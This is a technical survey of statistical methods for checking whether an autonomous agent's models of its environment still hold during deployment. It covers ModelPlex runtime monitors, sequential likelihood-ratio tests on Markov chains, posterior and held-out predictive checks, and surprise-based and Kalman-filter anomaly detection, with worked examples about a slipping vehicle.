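Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a controller will keep a machine safe. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the proof is about a model and covers the real machine only as far as the model is adequate. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method that uses a theorem prover to turn such a model into a runtime check.

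Their main example is a water tank with maximum level m, whose controller sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds. If the level was x at the last sample and is x⁺ after t seconds, the check is

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,  x⁺ = x + f·t,  0 ≤ t ≤ ε,

with neither level below zero. The first condition fails if the controller chose a flow that could overfill the tank before its next decision. The second fails if the water did not behave as modelled, and the third if the controller ran late. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the tank is safe as long as every pair of successive samples passes. The theorem prover does the hard work before deployment, which leaves a formula with 58 operations to evaluate at each sample.

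In a simulation sampled every 2 seconds, an unmodelled inflow began at 12 seconds and the monitor detected it at 14. A second monitor, which checked only the controller's commands, did not detect it because the commands were fine. The inflow was small enough for the fallback to keep the tank from overflowing.

A failed ModelPlex check is weaker evidence than an empty consistency set, because the derived formula can be stricter than the model. For example, the formula may allow only one controller decision between samples where the model allows several. A failure means that the safety proof no longer covers the machine, which is a good reason to switch to the fallback, but the model may still be true.

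Real water levels also never equal x + f·t exactly, so this version of the check would call the fallback far too often. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add limits for sensor error, clock drift and disturbances in the flow, and the designers again have to choose how wide those limits are. Their later paper, *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018), treats disturbances between a command and its physical effect more generally, with wheel slip as an example. It models slip as a bounded loss of control rather than an event with a probability, so a large enough loss would contradict the model outright.

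The later paper also proves when a fallback can restore safety. A monitor can intercept a bad command before it takes effect, but it can detect a change in the physics only from the effects. The proof for that case assumes that the fallback took over when the change began. The 2016 method includes another monitor that checks before each command whether a deviation of a given size could make the machine unsafe by the next sample. This protects the machine only if the real deviation is no larger than the given size.

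### Discarding models one at a time

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) extends ModelPlex to an agent with a finite list of candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every model still on the list. After each action it discards any model whose monitor checks fail, so it becomes less cautious as it learns. In a simulated cruise-control task, where an unknown factor scaled the car's acceleration, this agent had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method that started from a single model had 204.

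Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent never enters an unsafe state and never discards the accurate model, but both results assume that the list contains an accurate model. The second result also requires each monitor to fail only when observations contradict its model, which rules out monitors that are stricter than their models.

If no model on the list is accurate, the agent may eventually discard all of them. The published algorithm permits an action if it is safe under every remaining model. When no models remain, every action meets that condition, so the agent would have no restrictions. The algorithm has no instruction for this case because it assumes that at least one model is accurate. Designers who cannot rely on that assumption would have to add a test for an empty list and a fallback policy.

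## How much data does a single trajectory provide?

The detection delays calculated for the betting monitors are based on treating each step as an independent draw. A working agent produces a single trajectory, a sequence of states and actions in which each state depends on the one before, and it usually cannot restart. Suppose the vehicle's true slip chance is 0.40 on bridges, where it spends 2 per cent of its steps, and 0.10 elsewhere. Its models allow the 0.10 but not the 0.40. In 1,000 steps it spends about 20 on bridges, and the other 980 may contain no evidence of the error. If each crossing takes ten steps, those 20 come from only two crossings on average, and some stretches of 1,000 steps include none.

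Some model errors never show up in a single trajectory, however long it runs. Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin (2017), in *Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory*, give the example of a random walk on a graph with seven nodes. Nodes 5 to 7 form a triangle with no link to the rest. Nodes 1 to 4 form a square in one version of the graph and are all linked to one another in the other. A walk that starts in the triangle stays there, so observing it can't reveal which version is correct. An observer who could restart the walk among nodes 1 to 4 could tell the versions apart by watching for a diagonal move, which is possible only if all four are linked.

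### Why the policy cancels

The agent also chooses its own actions, often in response to what it has just seen. This turns out not to affect the validity of a likelihood-ratio test. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, write the probability of a trajectory under a model p as the probability of its starting state times one factor for each step k:

π_k(a_k | h_k) · p(s_{k+1} | s_k, a_k).

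Here s_k and a_k are the state and action at step k, h_k is the history up to step k, and π_k is the probability with which the agent picks an action given that history. Under a rival model q with the same starting distribution, every p becomes a q, and the π factors stay as they are. The agent may have used its models to work out the policy, but once the history is fixed, so are the action probabilities. They cancel in the likelihood ratio, which leaves one factor for each step:

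q(s_{k+1} | s_k, a_k) / p(s_{k+1} | s_k, a_k).

*Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) leaves the policy out of the likelihood from the start.

The false-alarm guarantee still holds, for the same reason. Suppose p is true and the agent has just taken action a in state s. The expected payoff of one unit staked on q against p is the sum, over possible next states s′, of p(s′ | s, a) · q(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s, a). This equals the sum of q(s′ | s, a), which is at most 1. So the bet is never favourable, whatever the history or action, and Ville's inequality applies as before. The guarantee holds even if the agent learns, changes its goals or reacts to the monitor's readings, and the monitor doesn't need access to the policy.

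The argument requires that the agent's choice carry no information about the next state beyond what the model's state contains. Suppose the vehicle swerves only when its camera detects ice, but the monitor's record omits the camera data. The vehicle will then slip after swerving more often than a model of the average road predicts, and the monitor may reject that model even though it is right about the average road.

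Wang and Si build such a test into an agent. The agent follows the best policy for a candidate worst-case model while running an anytime-valid likelihood-ratio test on that model. If the test rejects the model, the agent switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the current stage. The expected detection delay is logarithmic in the inverse of the false-alarm probability. Wang and Si assume throughout that the uncertainty set contains the true environment, so a rejection means only that the environment is some other member of the set. Detecting misspecification would require extending the test to every member.

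### Testing one state at a time

Each time an agent takes the same action in the same state, the next state is an independent draw from the same distribution. This Markov property lets a monitor treat a dependent trajectory as many small independent samples. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) use it in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* to estimate an unknown MDP. They divide the allowed error probability among the state–action pairs and update a pair's anytime-valid estimate each time the agent visits it. Their implementation needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. They could reset the system to its starting state, which a deployed agent generally can't do, but resets only affect how often the agent visits a pair, so the estimates are valid without them.

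Dividing the error probability among state–action pairs requires only moderately more data. If the vehicle had 100 pairs and α = 0.01, each pair would get 0.0001. Rejecting a slip chance of 0.20 in favour of 0.40 would then take about 88 visits to the faulty pair instead of 44. The main difficulty is waiting for the vehicle to make those visits.

Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain*, work out how long detection can take when there is one model to test and no guess about how it might be wrong. An MDP with a fixed policy becomes a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Their tester receives a known reference chain and one trajectory from an unknown chain. It must decide, with error probability at most δ, whether the two chains are identical or differ by more than ε in at least one state. The difference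 in a state is the total variation distance between the two next-state distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

The tester first counts the visits to each state. It compares these counts with the numbers expected from the reference chain's stationary distribution, which gives the share of steps the chain spends in each state in the long run. If any count is more than 50 per cent above or below the expected number, the tester rejects the reference chain. Otherwise it applies an ordinary test designed for independent draws to the transitions out of each state, and rejects the chain if any of these tests fails.

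The number of visits to a state is random, which complicates the proof. If a state often leads back to itself, a record with many visits to it probably contains unusually many of these returns. The transitions are therefore not independent draws once the number of visits is given. Wolfer and Kontorovich avoid this problem in their analysis by fixing the number of transitions per state in advance, at half the expected number of visits, and using only that many from the start of the record. An anytime-valid test does not need this step because it is valid at every number of visits simultaneously.

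Up to a constant and logarithmic factors, the trajectory length that suffices is

(1/π\*) · max(√d/ε², t_mix).

Here d is the number of states and π\* is the stationary probability of the rarest one. The mixing time, t_mix, is the number of steps after which the starting state has little effect on the distribution of the current state, meaning that, from any start, this distribution is within a total variation distance of 1/4 of the stationary distribution. The factor √d/ε² is the number of visits the test in each state needs, and dividing by π\* converts visits to the rarest state into steps.

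For a chain with 100 states, the rarest of which takes up one step in 1,000, and ε = 0.2 (the difference between slip chances of 0.40 and 0.20), √d/ε² is 250. With a mixing time of 50 steps, the formula gives 250,000 steps. With a mixing time of 2,000 steps, it gives 2 million, because the mixing time now exceeds 250 and determines the result. Estimating the whole chain to the same accuracy, instead of testing it, replaces √d with d and takes 2.5 million steps in either case.

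Wolfer and Kontorovich also show that no tester can do much better in general. For some reference chains, any tester needs on the order of √d/(ε²π\*) steps, and for others d · t_mix. Many chains need fewer steps than the general formula gives, because each state leads to only a few others. For a random walk on a network of d places with Δ neighbours each, √d/ε² becomes √Δ/ε². With 100 places, four neighbours per place and ε = 0.2, this reduces the number of visits from 250 to 50.

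These figures depend only on the reference chain, and the unknown chain can be of any kind. If the unknown chain gets stuck and never reaches the state where the two chains differ, its visit counts will not match those expected from the reference chain, and the tester will reject for that reason.

That is an advantage over watching transitions alone, but the expected visit counts depend on the policy as well as the model, so an agent that only changed its route could trigger the count check even if its models were right. A monitor for a learning agent would have to drop the counts or recompute them, and the theorem covers neither case. The tester also gives only one verdict, at the end of a record whose length is fixed in advance. *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains* (2025) handles controlled actions with a chi-square test of a fully specified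 model, but the test's error probability is correct only in the limit of long records.

### Differences that a trajectory can show

Total variation in the worst state counts an error in full, however rarely the chain visits that state. Daskalakis and colleagues defined a distance that reflects how well a single trajectory can distinguish two chains. They form a matrix whose entry for a move from i to j is the square root of P_ij · Q_ij, the product of the two chains' probabilities for that move. The distance is 1 minus the largest eigenvalue of this matrix. It is zero exactly when the chains share a group of states that neither ever leaves and have identical transition probabilities within it, like the triangle in their example.

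For a vehicle driving only on ice, with independent slips, the eigenvalue for 0.40 against 0.20 is

√(0.40 · 0.20) + √(0.60 · 0.80) ≈ 0.976,

and the distance is 0.024. The overlap between the two distributions of n-step records is 0.976ⁿ, which falls to about a third after 44 steps. This ε is therefore on a different scale from Wolfer and Kontorovich's, under which the same two models differ by 0.2.

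Daskalakis and colleagues prove their testing results for symmetric chains, in which a move from i to j is always as probable as a move from j to i. For n states, their test needs a trajectory of length about n/ε, up to logarithmic factors, plus a term that depends on how long the reference chain takes to reach its states. They conjectured that the extra term was unnecessary. Fried and Wolfer (2021) report in *Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains* that Cherapanamjeri and Bartlett removed this term in 2019, but their test needs a length of about n/ε⁴. Fried and Wolfer extended that result to reversible chains, which look statistically the same when run backwards. Their test needs a length of about 1/(ε⁴π\*) and requires the two chains' stationary probabilities to agree closely in every state.

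Neither symmetry nor reversibility is a realistic assumption for most agents. For example, a delivery robot collects a parcel, carries it and puts it down, and the same sequence in reverse is a different activity. Wolfer and Kontorovich's bound requires neither assumption, so it is more useful here even though it uses a cruder distance.

### A whole set of chains

A pessimistic agent has many models to rule out. Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, treat an entire set of Markov chains as the hypothesis to reject and check after every step. If Q is the true chain and P a model, they define the visit-weighted divergence

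D(Q, P) = Σ_i π_i · KL(Q_i, P_i),

where π_i is the share of steps that the true chain spends in state i in the long run, and Q_i and P_i are the distributions of the next state after i. Each visit to i yields KL(Q_i, P_i) nats against P on average, so D is the average evidence per step. Let D\* be the smallest D over all models in the set. A test that has false-alarm probability at most α, and is certain to reject eventually when the set is wrong, must satisfy

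expected delay ≥ log(1/α)/D\* − 2C/π_min.

Here π_min is the smallest of the π_i, and C is a constant that depends on the true chain and grows as mixing slows. The subtracted term allows for a run that starts or stops in states that provide an unusually large or small amount of evidence. For independent data, the term is zero and the bound reduces to that of Agrawal and colleagues.

In the bridge example, suppose the models can set separate slip chances for bridges and ordinary road, each between 0.05 and 0.20, and get everything else right. The nearest model has a slip chance of 0.10 on the road and 0.20 on bridges. D\* is 0.02 × 0.105 = 0.0021 nats per step. With α = 0.01, the main term of the bound is about 2,200 steps, of which 44 are on bridges.

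If every model instead had to use the same slip chance everywhere, the best-fitting value would be 0.106, which matches neither ordinary roads nor bridges. D\* would rise to 0.0060 and the main term would fall to about 760 steps. Models that link different states are easier to contradict because data from ordinary roads also limit the slip chances they can assign to bridges. Planners often prefer sets without such links because the worst case is easier to compute.

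When the rarest state takes up 2 per cent of steps, the subtracted term is at least 3,500 steps unless successive states are independent. At α = 0.01, the formula then guarantees no minimum delay for the bridge example. This is a weakness of the general formula, because the bound for independent data, applied to the bridge steps alone, still requires 44 of them.

Sethi and colleagues also give a test that matches the main term as α shrinks. It keeps a count N_x of the visits to each state x and the observed frequencies Q̂_x of the next state. After each step it computes

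L = min over P in the set of Σ_x N_x · KL(Q̂_x, P_x),

and it rejects the set when L reaches

log(1/α) + (m − 1) · Σ_x [1 + log(1 + N_x/(m − 1))],

where m is the number of states. The second term pays for estimating the true chain from the same data. Subtracting it from L and exponentiating gives an e-process, so the test is anytime-valid.

With many states, this second term determines the delay. In a simulation with α = 0.05, the test took an average of 666 steps to reject a wrong set with 32 states, 2,517 steps with 64 and 9,701 with 128. Doubling the number of states nearly quadrupled the delay, as expected from a threshold that grows roughly with m². For 64 states and 2,517 evenly spread visits, the threshold is about 6,000 nats, of which log(1/α) contributes 3. The match with the lower bound is therefore of little use for predicting the delay of a monitor with 64 states and an ordinary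 α. Computing time also grew, from 0.02 seconds per step with 32 states to 0.69 with 128.

### A faulty sampler and a car in a valley

Sethi and colleagues first applied the test to Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a target distribution by running a chain whose stationary distribution is that target. The test had to reject the set of all five-state chains with stationary probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. A faulty sampler spent about 31 per cent of its time in the last state instead of 40 per cent. The evidence against the set grew roughly linearly, at about the rate predicted from D\*.

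A correct sampler triggered no false alarms in 100 runs, although α = 0.05 would have allowed five on average. This suggests that the threshold is higher than necessary. Sethi and colleagues also estimate the true false-alarm probability at about 10⁻³⁰, but this estimate is unreliable because they computed it by reweighting runs of the faulty sampler. About 28 per cent of that sampler's steps are moves that the correct one never makes, so nearly every run has probability zero under the correct sampler and adds nothing to the estimate.

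Their other application is closer to an agent's uncertainty set. Many learning algorithms assume a linear MDP, in which the transition probabilities are linear functions of a few known features of the state and action. Sethi and colleagues tested this assumption on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. They divided position and velocity into an 8 × 8 grid, chose among three actions at random, and set α = 0.01. With three, five or seven features, the evidence against linearity grew steadily over 20 runs. It grew fastest and led to the earliest rejection with three features, because a model with fewer features is less able to fit the data.

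The evidence may partly reflect the grid instead of a failure of linearity in the underlying task. Where the car goes next depends on its exact position and velocity, so two cars in the same cell can move to different cells under the same action, and the sequence of cells is not quite a Markov chain. An agent with good models would have the same problem if its monitor rounded off the readings.

### Continuous states and neural networks

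Part of the theory carries over to continuous states. If a model gives a probability density for the next state, the ratio of two densities is still a fair bet and the policy still cancels out. Playing a separate game against each neural network in an ensemble therefore works, provided the networks output densities that the monitor can evaluate.

The results on trajectory length are harder to extend to continuous states because they rely on repeated visits to the same state, and a continuous trajectory may never visit exactly the same state twice. Sethi and colleagues list even chains with countably many states as an open problem. Kueffner and colleagues suggest grouping continuous states into finitely many and enlarging the uncertainty set to allow for the grouping error. The larger set would protect against false alarms caused by that error, but it would take longer to reject. If the monitor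 receives only noisy readings of a hidden state, the readings need not form a Markov chain, and Sethi and colleagues leave that case open too.

For a set that contains every network of a given design, computing L again means searching for the best-fitting member, which is hard because such sets are generally not convex. Sethi and colleagues offer a statistic that takes less computation and never exceeds the original, so it keeps the false-alarm guarantee but has a longer delay. It still requires minimizing over the whole set, and they do not know whether a test can be both fast to compute and optimal for sets that are not convex.

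*Recurrent Neural Goodness-of-Fit Test for Time Series* (2024) uses a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, to condense each history into a list of numbers. These lists form a Markov chain, and the test compares its transitions in real data with those in data from the model. This makes long and complicated histories comparable, but the supporting results concern records whose length tends to infinity. They don't provide an anytime-valid false-alarm probability or a limit on the detection delay, both of which a monitor needs during deployment.

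## Can an agent check its models by simulating from them?

Likelihood tests can be hard to compute when the models are neural networks. A predictive check needs little more than the ability to run the models forward, which an agent that plans with them can usually do. The monitor simulates records from the agent's models and tests whether the real record would be unusual among them.

### Twenty slips in fifty steps

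Suppose the vehicle has recorded 20 slips in 50 steps, and its models are again the list of four with equal prior weights. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, describe a check that works as follows:

1. Draw a model at random, using the posterior weights.
2. Simulate 50 steps from that model.
3. Compute a statistic from the simulated record, here the number of slips.
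4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of simulated records with at least 20 slips.

The posterior gives 98 per cent of its weight to the 0.20 model, so nearly all the simulated records come from that model. They have 10 slips on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The real record has 20, about 3.5 standard deviations above that average, and only about 9 in 10,000 simulated records have that many or more. This check compares the data with what the 0.20 model would produce, whereas updating only compared that model with the other three.

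The check needs no rival model, unlike a bet. Gelman and colleagues defend rejecting a model without a replacement, since a consumer can refuse a defective product even if it is the only one on sale. In one of their examples, the set contained every image without negative values that might explain a brain scan. Even the best-fitting image had a chi-squared misfit of about 30,000, and random noise could account for at most about 23,000, so the scan contradicted every image in the set.

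A small posterior p-value is weaker evidence because it averages the individual models' p-values by posterior weight, so a model with little weight could fit the statistic well without raising the average much. To reject the whole set, the monitor needs even the largest p-value of any model in it to be small. For the vehicle, the largest p-value comes from the 0.20 model and is also about 9 in 10,000. Bayarri and Berger (2000), in *P Values for Composite Null Models*, warn that the largest p-value is often too large to be useful. They mention a compromise from 1994, which takes the largest p-value among only the models in a confidence set, then adds the probability that this set misses the true model.

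### Prior, posterior and held-out checks

*Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (Box, 1980) popularised a check that draws its models from the prior. Box (1982) argued that Bayesian methods completely solve estimation but cannot handle the most essential part of criticising a model, because their conclusions are conditional on the model.

For the vehicle, the prior check draws three quarters of its records from models with slip chances below 0.20, so only about 2 in 10,000 records have 20 slips or more. This p-value is lower partly because of the prior weights, and it can mislead. A monitor that rejects the set whenever the prior p-value is below 1 per cent rejects it at 16 slips or more. On a road with a slip chance of 0.20, it would wrongly reject the set in 3 per cent of runs, because the 1 per cent limit holds only on average over the four models.

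A vague prior can cause a worse problem by making the prior check fail on data that pass the posterior check. Gelman and colleagues imagine 100 readings with a known spread and an unknown mean. The prior allows the mean to be anywhere between −100,000 and 100,000. The readings average 5.1, and the largest is 8.1. In the posterior check, 15 per cent of simulated data sets have a larger maximum, which is unremarkable. In the prior check, nearly all of them do, so the real maximum looks far too small. The basic guarantee of a pessimistic policy depends on which models are in the set, whatever their prior weights, so failing a check that can fail because of the weights alone is a poor reason to reject the set.

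Rubin (1984) formally defined the posterior version in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*. It largely avoids this dependence on the prior, but it tests the models on the same data used to fit them. In *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019) instead fit the models to one part of the data and check them on another.

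A posterior check can miss a change in the road that a held-out check detects. Suppose the vehicle's models allow any slip chance, all equally probable beforehand. It records 2 slips in 25 steps on a dry road, then 10 in the next 25 on ice. A posterior check on the total passes because the models, fitted to all 50 steps, give a slip chance of about 0.25, which is consistent with 12 slips. A held-out check fits the models to the first 25 steps only and predicts about 2.8 slips in the next 25. Fewer than 1 per cent of the records it simulates for those steps have 10 or more slips.

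Moran and colleagues prove that their check is calibrated, meaning that when the model is correct, a p-value below 0.05 occurs about 5% of the time. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022) develops two ways to split the data that keep most of the speed and simplicity of posterior checks. The drawback for an agent is that it cannot test its models on the steps it used to fit them, and the result depends on where it splits the data.

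### What the statistic can reveal

If the models include every possible slip chance, the total number of slips always passes a posterior check. After 20 slips in 50 steps, the posterior is centred near 0.40, so the simulated records also have about 20 slips. Bayarri and Berger show that the p-value for this check concentrates around one half in long records, whatever the true slip chance, and they call the result useless. For the vehicle, though, passing the check is correct, since 0.40 is now one of its models.

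Those models still assume that slips are independent. Suppose the 20 slips came in five patches of four, with dry road before, between and after them. The record then switches between slipping and not slipping 10 times. If slips were independent, records with 20 slips in 50 steps would average 24 switches, with a standard deviation of 3.4, and only about 2 in 100,000 would have 10 or fewer.

This calculation fixes the number of slips at 20 in every simulated record, a practice that Gelman and colleagues allow. With that number fixed, all arrangements of the slips are equally probable under every model, so a single p-value applies to the whole set of models.

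*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) checks models of its participants' choices in a similar way, with separate statistics for how often they chose to work, how often they switched and how much they earned. It counts a statistic as reproduced if more than 97.5 per cent of the simulated values are within 0.05 of the observed one. A tolerance like this could help an agent ignore contradictions that hardly affect what it should do. For example, a true slip chance of 0.21 contradicts the vehicle's original set but hardly changes how the vehicle should drive.

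Gelman and colleagues recommend choosing statistics according to what the model is for. They cite models that fitted a sample total badly and estimated the population total poorly, but could estimate the median very well. For a vehicle that has to brake, the longest run of slips may matter more than the total number. Gelman and colleagues also see no need to correct for using several statistics, because they are describing different aspects of a model's fit. But a monitor that calls the fallback policy whenever any statistic fails does need a correction, such as dividing α among the statistics.

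### Do posterior checks use the data twice?

Bayarri and Berger object that a posterior check uses the data twice, first to fit the models and then to judge them. In one of their examples, readings have a mean of zero under every model, and only the spread is unknown. The check's statistic is the distance of the sample mean from zero. With four readings, the p-value never falls below 0.12, however many standard deviations the sample mean is from zero. This is because a sample mean far from zero shifts the posterior toward large spreads, under which such a mean is not unusual.

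*Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes simulating from a single best estimate as the frequentist version of the check. This version lowers the floor only to 0.046. Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura show that both versions remain too lenient in large samples when the statistic's average value depends on the unknown parameters. The posterior version is the more lenient.

Flexible models make this worse. Gelman and colleagues consider a linear model with 200 parameters and 250 data points. The misfit of the best-fitting version is three standard deviations larger than expected, but in a posterior check of the same data it is only one standard deviation larger. The check loses little sensitivity with the vehicle's original models, because their posterior cannot move past 0.20 however many slips occur. It could lose much more with a set of large neural networks.

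Gelman (2010) replies that the analysis does not use the data twice, since it conditions on them only once. Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, adds that a p-value that stays near one half can be the right answer. Suppose a reading has a standard deviation of 1, and the prior for its mean is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 100. For a reading of 500, a p-value recalibrated to be uniform under the prior would be about 3 in 10 million, while the posterior p-value is 0.486. Gelman prefers the second figure because the fitted model's mean is about 500, so the model now predicts well.

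His other example shows a weakness in posterior checks. Of 1,000 data points, 990 are missing, and the monitor fills them in from the model before testing whether the data are skewed. The test almost never rejects the model, even if the ten real points are clearly skewed, because the model supplied nearly all the data. An agent that fills in hidden states from its own models has the same problem.

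Others also disagreed about double use of the data. According to Bayarri and Berger's *Rejoinder* (2000), Michael Evans argued that only splitting the data avoids it, while Hal Stern took the opposite view.

Bayarri and Berger propose removing the statistic's information from the posterior before simulating. In the example with four readings, this gives the same p-value as an ordinary t-test, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. The method does not help when the statistic is the total number of slips and the models allow any slip chance, because the total contains all the record's information about that chance. Removing that information leaves only the prior, which gives 20 slips in 50 steps a p-value of 0.61.

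Gelman's defence is reasonable if the aim is a fitted model that predicts well. But a monitor has to raise alarms, and at α = 0.01 it will never raise one if its p-value cannot fall below 0.12.

### Predicting each step before seeing it

A monitor that repeats these checks after every step accumulates false alarms, as repeated significance tests do. A posterior check also refits the models each time to the same steps it then tests them against. Dawid's *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* describes an approach that avoids this second problem, in which the forecaster issues a probability for the next outcome and updates only after observing it.

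For slips, let p_i be the forecast for step i, and let x_i be 1 if the wheel slips and 0 otherwise. The test statistic is

Z = Σ(x_i − p_i) / √(Σ p_i(1 − p_i)).

If the forecasts are right, Z is approximately standard normal in long records. With the four-model list, the forecasts start at 0.125 and rise towards 0.20. If slips arrive at exactly their average rate on ice, the forecasts total about 9.3 slips in 50 steps, compared with 20 observed, and Z is about 3.9. The posterior check gave only 3.5 because the agent had already used those 20 slips to choose the model.

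The normal approximation is poor while the models are still learning. On a road with a slip chance of 0.20, the forecasts for the first 50 steps add up to about 8 slips, but the average number that occur is 10. Z is then typically about 0.8, even though one of the models is true.

Forecasting first also does not make it safe to test Z after every step. In *Prequential probability*, Dawid and Vovk instead test once, when the sum of p_i(1 − p_i) reaches a level chosen beforehand. They also describe a gambler who bets against each forecast, which leads to the anytime-valid tests described earlier. But when forecasts are averaged over several models, the false-alarm limit holds only on average over the prior, so any one of the vehicle's four models could have a false-alarm probability of up to 4α. Raising the alarm threshold from 1/α to 4/α corrects this but delays detection on ice by about 13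 steps.

Dawid and Vovk require that an assessment depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes. A monitor can therefore assess a neural network without knowing how it works or what it would have predicted in other circumstances. The monitor can also test only certain steps, provided it selects them using only earlier observations. In the record with five patches of four slips, 15 of the 20 steps that follow a slip are also slips. Forecasts near 0.40 predict only about 8, so testing just these steps reveals the clustering.

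### Checks on learned dynamics

Predictive checks also apply to learned models of how an agent's surroundings change. *SJEPA* (2026) describes how to simulate from such a model when its parameters are uncertain. Each simulated future uses one complete transition model, which is drawn from the posterior and kept for the whole simulation, while the noise is drawn anew at every step.

The monitor should use the same model throughout each simulated record. In the vehicle example, 50-step records simulated this way, with equal weights on the four models, have a standard deviation of 3.6 slips. If the monitor drew a new model at every step, the standard deviation would fall to 2.3, and ordinary records would look extreme. *SJEPA* suggests measuring prediction accuracy separately for each number of steps ahead.

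A robot experiment shows how much the number of simulated steps can matter. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) reports a held-out check of a learned model for a real block-pushing task. The researchers ran the model forward along the robot's actual actions and compared the predicted rewards with those computed from the real episode. The error rose from 7 per cent of the reward's spread within an episode at one step ahead to 43 per cent at seven steps, which was as far as the robot planned. A check of only one-step predictions would have missed most of the error at seven steps.

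They also replaced the actual action with another that the planner might have chosen from the same state. This raised the one-step error by only about 9 per cent, so the model's predictions depended only modestly on the action. Such a model can predict well along the usual route but poorly predict what a different action would do.

When an agent only approximates its posterior, a failed check can result from inaccurate inference or from a simulator that cannot produce the data. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the check cannot distinguish between these causes. The set may contain a model that fits but that the approximation missed, so the failure is a reason for caution but does not justify rejecting the set.

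Passing is also weak evidence. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) notes that an approximate posterior that has collapsed onto the single best-fitting model might pass perfectly.

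## Why do surprise monitors mistake noise for model failure?

A monitor can also score each prediction as soon as the outcome arrives, without simulating any records. The usual score is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome. If a model gives a slip a probability of 0.20, a slip has a surprise of 1.61 nats and a step without one has a surprise of 0.22 nats. High surprise can mean either that the model is wrong or that the environment is hard to predict.

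Let Q be the true distribution of the next observation and P the model's. The average surprise is

H(Q) + KL(Q, P).

Expected surprise is the sum of the entropy H(Q), which would remain even under a perfect model, and the divergence, which measures the model's error. A threshold on raw surprise applies to this sum, so noise alone can exceed it.

Suppose a machine draws one of 1,000 equally probable numbers, and a model predicts those probabilities correctly. The surprise is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, at every draw. Now suppose a second model gives a component a failure probability of 0.0001 per step, when the component fails on one step in ten. Each failure produces a surprise of 9.2 nats, but the other steps produce almost none, so the average is 0.92 nats. If the second model were right, the average would be 0.001 nats. An alarm set to go off at an average of 2 nats would therefore flag the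 correct model and miss the one that underestimates the failure rate by a factor of 1,000.

Many monitors use prediction error instead of surprise. Squared error has the same problem, because it equals the surprise under a normal distribution with fixed variance, apart from scaling and a constant. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that a large error from a learned model may indicate a fault or just dynamics that are hard to predict.

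### Subtracting the surprise the model expects

The surprise a model should expect on average is its own entropy, H(P). Subtracting this from the measured surprise leaves zero for the 1,000-way draw and 0.92 nats for the failing component, which ranks the two correctly. On ice, the vehicle's 0.20 model has an average surprise of 0.78 nats, compared with an expected 0.50.

The subtraction leaves KL(Q, P) + H(Q) − H(P). If the world is less noisy than the model predicts, the entropy terms can cancel the divergence. If the machine jams and produces the same number every time, the surprise is still 6.9 nats per draw, exactly as expected, although the model is now badly wrong. Similarly, if all the vehicle's models assign equal probability to a slip pulling it left or right, and on a sloping road every slip pulls it left, the surprise does not change. Yet a gambler who bet everything on "left"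 each time would have 128 times the original stake after seven slips.

A typicality test applies the subtraction to a whole record and rejects the model if the average surprise is too far above or below the model's entropy. Over 100 steps, the average surprise under the 0.20 model has a mean of 0.50 nats and a standard deviation of 0.055. Forty slips put the average five standard deviations above the mean, and no slips put it five below. The record with no slips is the most probable single record under this model, so a monitor that checked only for high surprise would never flag it.

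Typicality tests miss the same model failures that the subtraction misses, and rare events make their thresholds unreliable. If the component's true failure probability is 0.0001 per step, one failure in 100 steps puts the average surprise nearly ten standard deviations above its mean. This happens in 1 per cent of 100-step records, about seven times as often as a normal approximation predicts for averages more than three standard deviations above the mean.

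### The chi-squared test on Kalman-filter errors

Engineers have long used a version of this test with the Kalman filter, which tracks a hidden state through noisy measurements. At each step the filter predicts the next measurement and the covariance S of its own error. The innovation ν is the measurement minus the prediction. The test uses

ε = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν,

which is the squared error in units of the error the filter expects. If the model is linear and correct and the noise is Gaussian, ε has a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, where m is the number of measured quantities. The sum over n steps has nm degrees of freedom. The surprise minus its expected value is exactly (ε − m)/2, so this is a typicality test for Gaussian predictions. It allows for noise that varies from step to step, as long as S is right.

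If S, the error variance the filter expects, is wrong, a mistake about the noise and a mistake in the dynamics can cancel out in ε, the squared error divided by S. Suppose the filter expects speed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. The real noise is only 0.4 m/s, but faulty dynamics make every prediction 0.3 m/s too high. Since 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.5², ε averages 1, as it should for a correct model. Noise that is not Gaussian can instead cause false alarms. If one reading in 100 has noise ten times the usual size, ε averages nearly 2, and the test will often reject a filter whose model of the motion is right.

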